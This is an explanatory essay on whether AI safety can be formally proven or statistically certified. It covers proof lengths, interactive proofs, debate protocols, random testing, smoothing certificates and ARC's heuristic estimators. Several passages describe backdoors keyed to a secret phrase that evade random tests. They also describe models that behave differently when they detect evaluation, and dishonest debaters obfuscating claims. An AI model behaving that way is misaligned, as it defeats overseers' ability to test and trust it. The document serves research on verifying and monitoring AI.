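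Nobody seems to have published a lower bound on the length of these proofs in particular. But an example that Robert Jeroslow devised for integer programming in 1974 gives one with little change. Take a network with 101 inputs between 0 and 1, and let the specification cover only inputs whose sum is exactly 50.5. The network adds up the distance of each input from its nearest whole number, and this total must be at least 0.25. For an input x, the distance is

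x − 2 · ReLU(x − 1/2).

The network meets the specification, and the proof is short. The nearest whole numbers add up to a whole number, which is at least 0.5 away from 50.5, so the distances add up to at least 0.5.

A verifier that splits cases one unit at a time needs a much longer proof, with at least 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵. Until it decides whether a unit is on or off, its linear constraints allow ReLU(x − 1/2) to be as large as x/2, which makes the distance 0. The undecided inputs can then bring the sum to 50.5 without adding to the total distance. No contradiction appears until the verifier has put at least 50 inputs on the same side of 1/2, so each contradiction rules out at most one in 2⁵⁰ of the on/off patterns. Clause learning doesn't help, because each learned clause must also include at least 50 units.

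An AI system that writes its proofs in Lean can use the short argument instead. Lean can express nearly all of mathematics, including counting and rounding, so the lower bounds for resolution and for trees of cases don't apply to it. Cook and Reckhow's theorem still applies, because Lean also has fixed rules, and adding any fixed list of axioms wouldn't change that. A short Lean proof can start a long computation, so proof length here includes the checker's steps. No one knows whether any safe network that someone would want to deploy lacks a short proof of safety.

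### What AI provers did in 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that part of an idealised fluid can reach infinite speed even if the forces driving it vary smoothly, which settles one of the Clay Institute's prize problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, exchanging almost five million messages. Another AI model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the cost of the computing at several million dollars.

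Anthropic's model Claude has written even longer proofs. It took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic describes as 13 million lines of Lean with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, has 17.4 million lines. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checking programs accepted the proof, but nobody can explain why it works.

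People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper. Checkers can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean accept a short, invalid proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Running several independently written checkers makes such bugs less likely to go unnoticed.

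Proofs about software are more like safety proofs, since they concern one particular object and every input it might receive. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes the largest such effort so far, which Anthropic carried out with the company Theorem. They turned existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large amounts of varied data to try to make it crash, into specifications. Claude then proved that the compiled programs never crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes. The proofs also rule out memory errors and failed assertions, but they rely on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux.

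The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian news site OpenNET, reports that a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed and wrote fixes for them. In separate work, it proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression program, conforms to the published standard.

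The number of inputs did not prevent these proofs. There are more than 10^150,000,000 different inputs that fit into 64 megabytes, but only about 10^5,000,000 prompts that fit into a context window of a million tokens. So the number of prompts alone does not put a claim about every prompt out of reach.

### Structure that people put there

Programs have a structure that proofs can use. Code that reads a file usually goes through it in a loop. To prove that the loop never reads past the end of the file, Claude can show that the read position starts inside the file and that each step keeps it there. Together, these two facts prove the loop safe for files of any length. Programmers design loops to stay inside the file, and if they make a mistake, someone can fix the code and prove the fixed version safe.

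The mathematical proofs had a similar advantage. The Navier–Stokes agents relied heavily on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combine an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that is not well-behaved. According to Quanta Magazine, the remaining step was to do this while keeping the driving force smooth. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude could draw on Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s and the theory around it.

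Although nobody designed a language model's weights in this way, training may have produced structure that a proof could use. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for such structure by trying to infer a network's algorithm from its weights.

### Proofs about a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether understanding a network makes proofs about it shorter. They trained 151 very small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention layer and none of the other layers that language models use. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so they could run each model on every one and measure its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

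All 151 models learned the same method. They give larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and then copy the numbers they attend to. If the input contains 60 and 12, nearly all the attention goes to 60, so the model outputs 60.

Gross and colleagues then wrote 102 proof strategies. Each one uses the weights to calculate a lower bound on the model's accuracy over all possible inputs. If a strategy can't prove that the model is right on an input, it counts that input as an error.

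| Strategy | Operations per model | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention scores and the last number's direct effect | 2 million | 61.0% |

The strategy in the second row works because attention takes a weighted average. Multiply the correct answer's lead over a rival by the total weight, and it becomes a sum with one term for each number in the input. Take the input 5, 9, 60, 12. If the 5 does more to reduce the lead than the 9, replacing the 9 with another 5 can only make things worse for the model. So if the model is right on all inputs made from 60, 12 and 5, and on all inputs made from 60, 12 and 9, it must also be right on this one. (The strategy also allows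 for the order of the numbers.)

This strategy takes time proportional to v³ · k², where v is the vocabulary size and k is the input length. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and prompts of 1,000 tokens, that is about 10²¹ operations, far fewer than it takes to train a frontier model. The number of prompts would therefore not be an obstacle, but the strategy works only for a transformer with a single attention layer.

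The faster strategies depend on knowing how the model works. Treating small numbers alike is safe only because the model gives them so little attention. Gross and colleagues also counted the free parameters each strategy leaves unexplained. Trying every input leaves about a billion, the strategy in the second row leaves 16,000, and the faster ones leave between 4,000 and 8,000. The guarantees also depended on how well the explanation fitted the model. For strategies that approximate the attention scores, proofs of the same length gave higher guarantees for models whose scores fitted the approximation better.

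### Errors that nobody can explain

The faster proofs guarantee less because the explanation never matches the weights exactly, and a proof must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose 10,000 small errors, each +0.001 or −0.001, add up in a model's output. If the signs are effectively random, the total is usually around 0.1 in size. A proof without information about the signs must allow for a total of 10.

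This happened with the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices. A single pattern, that larger numbers get more attention, accounts for almost all of the product and is about 600 times as strong as the next pattern, so approximating the product directly works well. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, which is faster, they had to assume that the four errors combined in the worst way. Their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

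With only one layer, Gross and colleagues could avoid the problem by multiplying the matrices out. A language model has dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them, so nobody can multiply its matrices into one. The researchers suspect that there is often no short, humanly understandable reason why random errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, a model could be safe even though no short proof of this kind exists.

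Even complete success would not have given these models the kind of proof a safety claim needs. At 99.92% accuracy, a model is wrong on about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, so the claim that it always outputs the largest number is false. Many trained networks make a few such mistakes. No prover can prove a false statement, so the developer has to repair the network first or make a weaker claim.

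In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues extended the method to other small networks, which had one hidden layer and had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs mainly for grading explanations of a network, because a precise and accurate explanation gives a tighter guarantee.

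Fully understanding a frontier model looks much harder. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks fully, which had proven difficult. The team now favours tools that could improve safety within 18 months, such as ones that translate a model's internal activity into text. These tools can help people notice a problem, but a proof can't rely on a translation that is only usually right.

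AI systems might succeed where people have not, since a proof doesn't have to make sense to anyone. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an example, and an AI prover could likewise find regularities in a model's weights that no researcher would recognise. It could also write much longer proofs. Even one line per weight would give a trillion lines for a trillion-parameter model, about 5,600 times as many as in all the no-crash proofs combined, but that is still conceivable.

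That would work only if the regularities account for nearly everything the model does. If the rest is noise whose effects cancel out for no particular reason, a better prover would have no further structure to use. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers could then estimate the noise's typical effect instead of assuming the worst case, and accept an argument weaker than a proof.

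## Can questioning an untrusted prover replace a written proof?

Some safe models may have no short written proof of their safety. A checker might still confirm quickly that such a model is safe by questioning an untrusted prover, because its answers can reveal more than a written proof would.

The standard example concerns two graphs, each a set of numbered nodes with lines between them. A prover claims that the graphs differ, meaning that no renumbering turns one into the other. No known type of short written proof works for all such claims. But the checker can secretly pick one of the graphs at random, randomly renumber its nodes, and ask the prover which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If one is a renumbered copy of the other, the prover can only guess, and when the test is repeated, the chance of guessing right 20 times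 in a row is less than one in a million.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, in which a checker with little computing power questions a prover it does not trust. An honest prover can convince the checker of any true claim, but even the most powerful prover has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan later showed that every claim in coNP has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time checker, and Adi Shamir extended this to all of PSPACE. So if a ReLU network is safe on every permitted input, there is an interactive proof of this, even if every written proof is too long to read.

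### The sum-check protocol

These results rely on the sum-check protocol, which proves how many settings of a formula's variables make the formula true. To prove a model safe, we use the protocol to show that this number is zero for a formula that is true exactly when the model fails.

Take a model with two input bits that fails whenever this formula is true:

(A or B) and (not A) and (not B)

No setting makes it true, so the model is safe. The first step is to turn the formula into a polynomial, as Goenka and Jhanwar (2026), in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT*, describe. "Not A" becomes 1 − a, "A or B" becomes a + b − ab, and "and" becomes multiplication:

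g(a, b) = (a + b − ab)(1 − a)(1 − b).

When a and b are 0 or 1, g is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false, so adding up g over the four settings of a and b counts the inputs on which the model fails. We can also calculate g for other numbers, such as a = 5, and the checker's questions rely on this. All arithmetic is modulo 13, so −20 counts as 6.

1. The prover claims that the total is 0 and sends a polynomial that should equal g(t, 0) + g(t, 1). The honest answer is t − t². Its values at t = 0 and t = 1 must add up to the claimed total, and they do, since both are 0. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 12, say 5, and calculates 5 − 25 = −20, or 6. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6.
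2. The prover sends a polynomial that should equal g(5, t). The honest answer is 6 + 10t + 10t². At t = 0 this is 6, and at t = 1 it is 26, or 0, so the sum is 6 as required. The checker picks another random number, say 3, and calculates 6 + 30 + 90 = 126, or 9.
3. The checker works out g(5, 3) without the prover's help. It is (−7) · (−4) · (−2) = −56, or 9. The two results match, and the checker accepts.

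Without the last clause, the formula is (A or B) and (not A). The model fails when A is false and B is true, so the claim of zero failures is false. The correct first polynomial is 1 − t², but the prover can't send it, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, not 0. If the prover sends t − t² again, it matches the correct polynomial only at t = 1. If the checker then picks 5, the prover has to defend the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6, when the sum is 2. The prover must therefore send another false polynomial in the second round, and the checker's own calculation at the end will almost always expose it.

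The checker misses a false polynomial only if it picks a number at which the false and correct polynomials agree. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d numbers, and the degree for each letter is the number of clauses that contain it. The degree here is 2 for A and 1 for B, so the prover succeeds with probability at most 2/13 + 1/13, or about 23%. Larger primes make this error probability much smaller. For a 3-SAT formula with m clauses and a prime p, Goenka and Jhanwar give the bound 3m/p. They take p greater than 2ⁿ for n letters, so that a nonzero count can't equal zero modulo p. With 300 letters and 1,000 clauses, the error probability is below 10⁻⁸⁶.

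### The prover's work

Interaction makes checking short but leaves proving as hard as before. With 300 letters, the checker needs 300 rounds and evaluates the polynomial only once. The honest prover's first message, however, is a sum of 2²⁹⁹ terms, one for each setting of the other 299 letters.

No protocol can make the honest prover fast in every case unless BPP contains NP. If the prover were always fast, anyone could run it and the checker together on one computer, which would give a fast randomised method for 3-SAT, which is NP-complete.

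The refutation of ETH has reduced the prover's running time, but only in theory. The prover must do more than count satisfying assignments, because the checker's random numbers turn the counts into weighted sums. Goenka and Jhanwar show that the new algorithms can calculate these sums too. If the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n, the prover's time falls from about 2ⁿ to 2^O(n/√log n).

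The prover can do much better on problems with helpful structure. *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) presents a model checker that answers questions about its own results. It decides whether a system described by true/false variables meets a requirement, such as always being able to return to its starting state. It represents sets of states as binary decision diagrams, graphs that can describe an enormous number of states compactly. The model checker then sends the verifier a list of its operations, and the verifier tests the results by asking random questions about polynomials, without repeating the work.

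Czerner and colleagues gave the prover up to 15 minutes per problem, and the checker never needed more than 3.6 seconds. The prover took at most 2.8 times as long to answer the checker's questions as to solve the problem. The checker's probability of accepting a wrong result was at most about one in four million. But iSMC took on average almost six times as long as NuSMV, an established model checker that offers no such proof.

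Acceptance here certifies the whole system, which a safety claim about a model would also require. A neural network verifier could in principle work the same way, which would help if its proof had too many cases to send. But the verifier would first have to check every case, and no verifier can do that for a claim about every prompt to a frontier model.

### Reading a few bits of a long proof

A checker can also save work on a written proof by reading only a tiny part of it. An ordinary proof could have its only mistake in any line, so a checker has to read every line. In the 1990s, complexity theorists proved the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which gives a way to rewrite any proof so that a mistake in the original causes contradictions throughout the new version. A checker that reads a few randomly chosen bits of the new version then has a good chance of finding a contradiction,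 and can repeat the test until the chance of missing a mistake is negligible.

But the rewritten proof is longer than the original, and somebody has to produce it. If even the shortest proof that a chatbot is safe is too long to write down, this method doesn't help.

Succinct arguments have the same limitation. They build on work by Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali. Versions known as SNARKs are already in wide use (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026, *How to Avoid Debate*). In Kilian's design, the prover first computes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the rewritten proof and sends it to the checker. The checker asks for a few bits of the proof, and the prover reveals them along with evidence that they match the fingerprint. A dishonest prover would have to break the cryptography to change a bit after seeing the questions, so the method is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

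The prover still needs a complete proof to start from. A developer who had one could use a succinct argument to convince a regulator without sending hundreds of millions of lines of proof, and some versions would also keep the model's weights secret.

Developers can use the same cryptography to prove that an output came from a particular model. This needs no search, because the prover only has to run the model and prove that each step of the calculation was correct. But the proof only establishes that y = f(x). It does not show that y satisfies the specification S. If the model gives instructions for making a pathogen, the proof is as valid as it would be for a harmless reply. Such proofs are useful for assuring customers that they are using the model that a regulator examined.

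### Debates before a human judge

Sum-check requires the claim to be a mathematical formula, because the checker asks about values such as a = 5 that are neither true nor false. A person can judge whether a clause in a contract is fair, but no polynomial expresses that judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that Shamir's theorem and the PCP theorem are false for computations that can consult a black box, such as human opinion.

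Their remedy is to have two provers compete. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed in 2018 that two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, but their theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side needs little more computing than the task itself. Suppose the task is to write a contract, and that justifying it takes T steps, some of which are human judgements:

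1. The first debater writes out all T steps.
2. The second debater either accepts them or names one that is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest debater's time is proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements stays constant however large T is. (The judge may question separate copies of each debater, which cannot coordinate their answers.)

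People do not always agree, so a second theorem treats each judgement as random. It assumes that if the probabilities of the individual judgements shift by at most δ, the probability of the final outcome shifts by at most Kδ. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repetition can raise that rate. The number of judgements grows with K² but not with T. For K = 1, the formula in the published protocol still gives about 20 million judgements of the disputed step.

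The theorems certify only single answers whose full justification a person could in principle have checked. When the trained system is in use, no person takes part, and users trust an answer if the second debater finds no fault with it.

Two AI systems could also debate whether a model is safe on every prompt. One would claim that it is, and the other would try to name a prompt on which it fails. The judge would only have to run the model on that prompt and look at the reply. But finding such a prompt is NP-hard in general, so the second debater may miss one that exists, and the first would then win with a false claim. If the first debater had a written proof of safety, a debate could reduce the judge's work to checking one line of it, but the debater would have to find the proof first.

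A follow-up, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), reduces the judge's work further. It proves that if a circuit of s logic gates can calculate the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million gates. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and it doesn't reduce their work.

### Flaws that neither side can find

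A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts that nobody can answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a number x is the product of two large secret primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that x is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals, and claims that none contains a factor of x. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor x to find out which.

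In prover-estimator debate, the honest side doesn't have to locate the flaw. The prover splits the main claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a claim whose probability looks wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and human judgement settles the last one. If there are ten intervals and neither debater knows which contains a factor, the estimator can give the claim that each interval has no factor a 10% chance of being false. The prover earns points only for correctly identifying errors in the probabilities, so it can't earn many here unless it knows more than the estimator.

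In their main result, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if training reaches a certain kind of equilibrium, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε on questions drawn from a given distribution, where ε can be small. This requires that the AI system can answer all the smaller claims that come up and that the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ. For example, suppose a conclusion depends on what most studies of a drug found, and two thirds of them found that it works. Overturning the majority means overturning a quarter of those favourable studies, so ρ = 4. The first version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 version corrects this.

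The splits also have to be small, because the bound on the estimator's work contains the factor 2^(3q), which is already about a billion for q = 10.

This method is poorly suited to proving that a model is safe on every prompt. If that claim splits into q claims about smaller sets of prompts, a single false one makes the whole claim false, so ρ is as large as q. After d rounds of splitting there are q^d sets, and the bound on the estimator's work grows with ρ^(2(d+1)). If each set is a single prompt, this factor is larger than the square of the number of prompts. Even where the method works, it guarantees only how often the trained model is right on a given distribution of questions, not that any particular answer is correct.

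Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. They give single-prover protocols for computations that are robust, meaning the result stays the same if a small fraction of the human judgements change. If that fraction is 1%, one of their protocols needs on the order of 100 judgements, because random checks would reveal any dishonesty large enough to change the result. They also cite a proof that no single-prover protocol works for every computation that consults a black box. The verdict that a model is safe on every prompt is not robust, since one unsafe reply overturns it.

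### Models that prove their own answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train a model to answer a question and then prove to a fixed checker that the answer is right. People write the checker and prove it sound, so a wrong answer has at most a small chance of being accepted, however the model was trained. Training affects only how often the model can prove its correct answers.

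They tested this on a transformer with 6.3 million parameters that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 30 and 42, the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair 3 and −2, because 3 · 30 − 2 · 42 = 6. The checker confirms that this equation holds and that 6 divides both 30 and 42. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 also divides the left side of the equation, which equals 6, so none can be larger than 6.

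| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards when the checker accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that also show intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The checker in this experiment asks no questions, so the proof is a short written certificate, like the quotient and remainder in FloatLib's divider. Amit and colleagues also prove that training on examples of accepted proofs will eventually produce a model that can prove nearly all its answers. The theorem assumes that the training objective is concave, which is generally false for neural networks. Their methods also require a separate model for each ability. The checker certifies only single answers, and only to questions for which somebody has precisely defined correctness.

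General-purpose models can already take part in longer exchanges, but not reliably. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 40 tasks that required proving true claims by answering a checker's questions, including the one about renumbered graphs. On average, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 21 and GPT-5.6 Terra on about nine. Some failures came from practical mistakes, such as not following the message format. When Shu and colleagues told Terra how each problem had been constructed and suggested a strategy, it solved 22. Each task had a hidden structure that made a proof feasible within ten minutes, and a claim about a frontier model may not have such a structure.

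These guarantees also depend on the checker following the protocol exactly. *Trust but Verify* (2026) borrows the structure of interactive proofs for conversations in which one language model questions another, but acknowledges that the formal guarantees do not carry over. A person who questions a chatbot about its answer has no guarantee either, because nobody has proved that their questions will usually expose a wrong answer.

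## Would a guarantee that holds with high probability be enough?

Random tests can support a guarantee that a model rarely fails, however large the model is. The tester needs a way to judge replies and a probability distribution D to draw prompts from. The tester can then conclude, for example, with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than one in a million prompts from D. The confidence is below 100% because the tests could miss failures by chance.

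A developer might want to be 95% confident that the model never fails, but random tests can't justify that confidence. Suppose a chatbot fails on exactly one of its 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-token prompts. Three billion random tests would have about a 3 × 10⁻⁴⁹⁹¹ chance of finding that prompt, so the results would almost certainly be the same as for a chatbot that never fails. Agarwal's argument from finitely many queries is right about random testing.

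### Counting failures and estimating their share

Counting a network's failures exactly is at least as hard as finding out whether it has any. Marzari (2026), in *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, calls the counting problem #DNN-Verification. If we allow only the inputs 0 and 1, one of Soltanalian's networks, built from a formula with m clauses, outputs more than m/3 − 1/6 exactly when the input satisfies the formula. If we treat an output above that threshold as a failure, the number of failures equals the number of satisfying settings. Counting those is complete for #P, the class of problems that involve counting the certificates for a "yes" answer. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a fast method for this counting would also solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including whether a network has a backdoor.

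Counting the bad inputs to within a factor of two is also hard because, like approximating the maximum output, it requires distinguishing zero from any positive number. Estimating the share of bad inputs to within a fixed margin is easy because it doesn't require distinguishing no failures from one.

| Question about a network with 0/1 inputs | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does it fail on any input? | NP-complete |
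| On exactly how many inputs does it fail? | #P-complete |
| On how many, to within a factor of two? | NP-hard |
| On what share, to within one percentage point? | About 9,600 random tests for 95% confidence |

### How many tests a low failure rate takes

If a model fails on a share p of the prompts in D, it passes N independent tests with probability

(1 − p)^N.

If a model's failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent tests drops below 5% once N is larger than about 3/p. So N tests without a failure support a failure rate below 3/N at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of one in a billion, the limit that Yao expects society to demand, takes about three billion tests. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes only 4.6 times as many tests, whereas supporting a rate a thousand times lower takes a thousand times as many.

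Three billion tests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $3 million at $1 per million tokens, which a frontier developer could afford. Judging the replies is harder, because nobody can read three billion of them. Another program has to do it, and the developer will miss any type of failure that this program doesn't detect. The developer also needs new prompts after every repair, because retraining may have fixed the model only on the prompts that exposed the failure.

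If a single failure would be catastrophic, a failure rate of one in a billion isn't low enough. Suppose a model will answer M prompts before its developer retires it, and the chance of even one catastrophic reply must stay below 1%. The failure rate then has to be below 0.01/M. Confirming that takes about 300 · M tests, or 300 times as many prompts as the model will answer in use.

### When the prompts don't come from D

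The guarantee can carry over to other distributions, but it gets weaker. If no prompt is more than r times as likely in real use as in D, the failure rate in real use is at most r times the rate in D. Suppose one in 10,000 prompts in D is in Yoruba, and the model fails on one in 1,000 of those and on no others. Its failure rate in D is one in ten million. A company that offers the model only to Yoruba speakers will see a rate of one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

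With an adversary, there is no useful limit on r. Someone who knows one bad prompt can send it every time, making the failure rate 100%. For example, a backdoor might open only when a prompt starts with a secret 20-token phrase. One random prompt in 10¹⁰⁰ starts with that phrase, so the model will pass any feasible number of random tests, but anyone who knows the phrase can open the backdoor every time.

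A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Paul Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that AI systems are already "fully aware that they are being evaluated". If so, tests bound the failure rate only on prompts that the model takes for tests. Copying prompts from real users removes some clues, but a test of whether an agent would sabotage a power grid has to use a simulated grid. In principle, a model could even behave safely until it sees something testers can't fake, such as the factors of a 2,048-bit number that nobody has been able to factor.

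### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can protect against an adversary who can make only small changes to an input. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard result in 2019. Take any classifier f. The smoothed classifier g adds random noise to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and outputs the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ for each number in the input. If f gives the most common label with probability at least p, where p is more than one half, then g gives that label to every input within a Euclidean distance of

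R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 the radius is about 1.16.

The proof looks for the worst possible f. When an attacker moves the input by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by d as well. Of all the regions that hold a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses most is everything on one side of a flat boundary, when the cloud moves straight towards that boundary. Its share falls to

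Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. For any other f, the label keeps at least this share.

The formula doesn't use the network's weights, so each input takes a fixed number of runs whatever f contains, and a backdoor in f can't change g's label within the radius. This is compatible with the hardness theorems because the guarantee is about g, and the noise averages out the abrupt changes that can make f hard to verify.

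The system estimates p by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, and for σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.9. Doubling the radius with the same noise would take about 500 trillion copies. Stronger noise also gives a larger radius, but it makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% for changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5. As with a Lipschitz bound, a certified label can still be wrong.

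### Certificates for language models

Smoothing for text usually hides or replaces words at random, because numerical noise can't be added to them directly. Suppose a classifier receives a random 100 of a prompt's 1,000 tokens, and the system takes a majority vote over many such draws. An attacker who replaces five tokens affects a draw only if the draw includes at least one of them, which happens 41% of the time. If the original prompt gets the label "harmful" in more than 91% of draws, the altered prompt must still get it in more than half. But the classifier has to recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its tokens.

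Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a simpler method in 2023 that needs no random numbers. To check a prompt, the system runs a safety filter on the full text and on the versions without the last token, the last two, and so on up to the last 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the filter flags a harmful request on its own, an attacker can't get it through by adding up to 20 tokens at the end, because one of the shortened versions is the original request. The 21 runs of the filter cover more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible endings if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The guarantee doesn't cover a reworded request, and the extra checks raise the risk of blocking harmless prompts.

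Other certificates bound how often a language model fails on a stated distribution. In 2025 Chengxiao Wang, Isha Chaudhary and colleagues treated conversations as random walks through a graph of related questions and calculated confidence intervals for the probability of a catastrophic reply. The lower bound was as high as 70% for the worst frontier model they tested. Proving a model unsafe this way takes few samples, but proving it safe takes many more, because even after 50 conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be almost 6%.

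### Estimating rare failures from a model's structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano leads, wants to estimate failure rates that are too low to measure by sampling. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies heuristic estimators, which take a description of a computation and a list of arguments about it and return a best guess. They treat events as independent unless an argument gives a reason not to. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² by sampling takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples, but for many circuits a heuristic argument can distinguish them in exponentially less time.

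ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, so finding one by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ tests. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would take about three million tests.

The estimate is weak because it assumes the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An argument that the conditions are connected would correct this, but until somebody finds one, nothing limits how wrong the estimate can be.

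ARC requires its estimators to be "mechanistic", a term it hasn't formally defined. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator must not extrapolate from the inputs it has examined to those it hasn't. Suppose a simple argument predicts that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs checked. Sampling would give an average of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ for a network with n input bits, because without a structural reason to revise the prediction, it would still use 0 as the average for the other inputs. It likewise would not extrapolate from good behaviour during tests to good behaviour elsewhere.

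### The no-coincidence conjecture

This approach works only if there are explanations to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed the principle that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give two inputs the same output. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and let P(C) be the universal property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time checker V, which reads C and a string π, such that:

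- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

Property P would be a surprising coincidence in a circuit that behaved like a random shuffle. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. Each of their outputs would end in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024, so we would expect about 1,024 violations. The probability of none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have P, but for a reason. For example, the circuit that flips every bit has P because it turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture implies that for every circuit with P, there is a short string that makes V accept, though ARC notes that the string might not be an explanation in any natural sense.

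Deciding whether P holds is coNP-hard. Given a formula with n variables, we can build a circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It leaves x and y unchanged, and it flips every bit of z unless x satisfies the formula. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when x satisfies the formula, so P holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If V had to be correct on every circuit, π would be a short certificate of unsatisfiability and NP would equal coNP.

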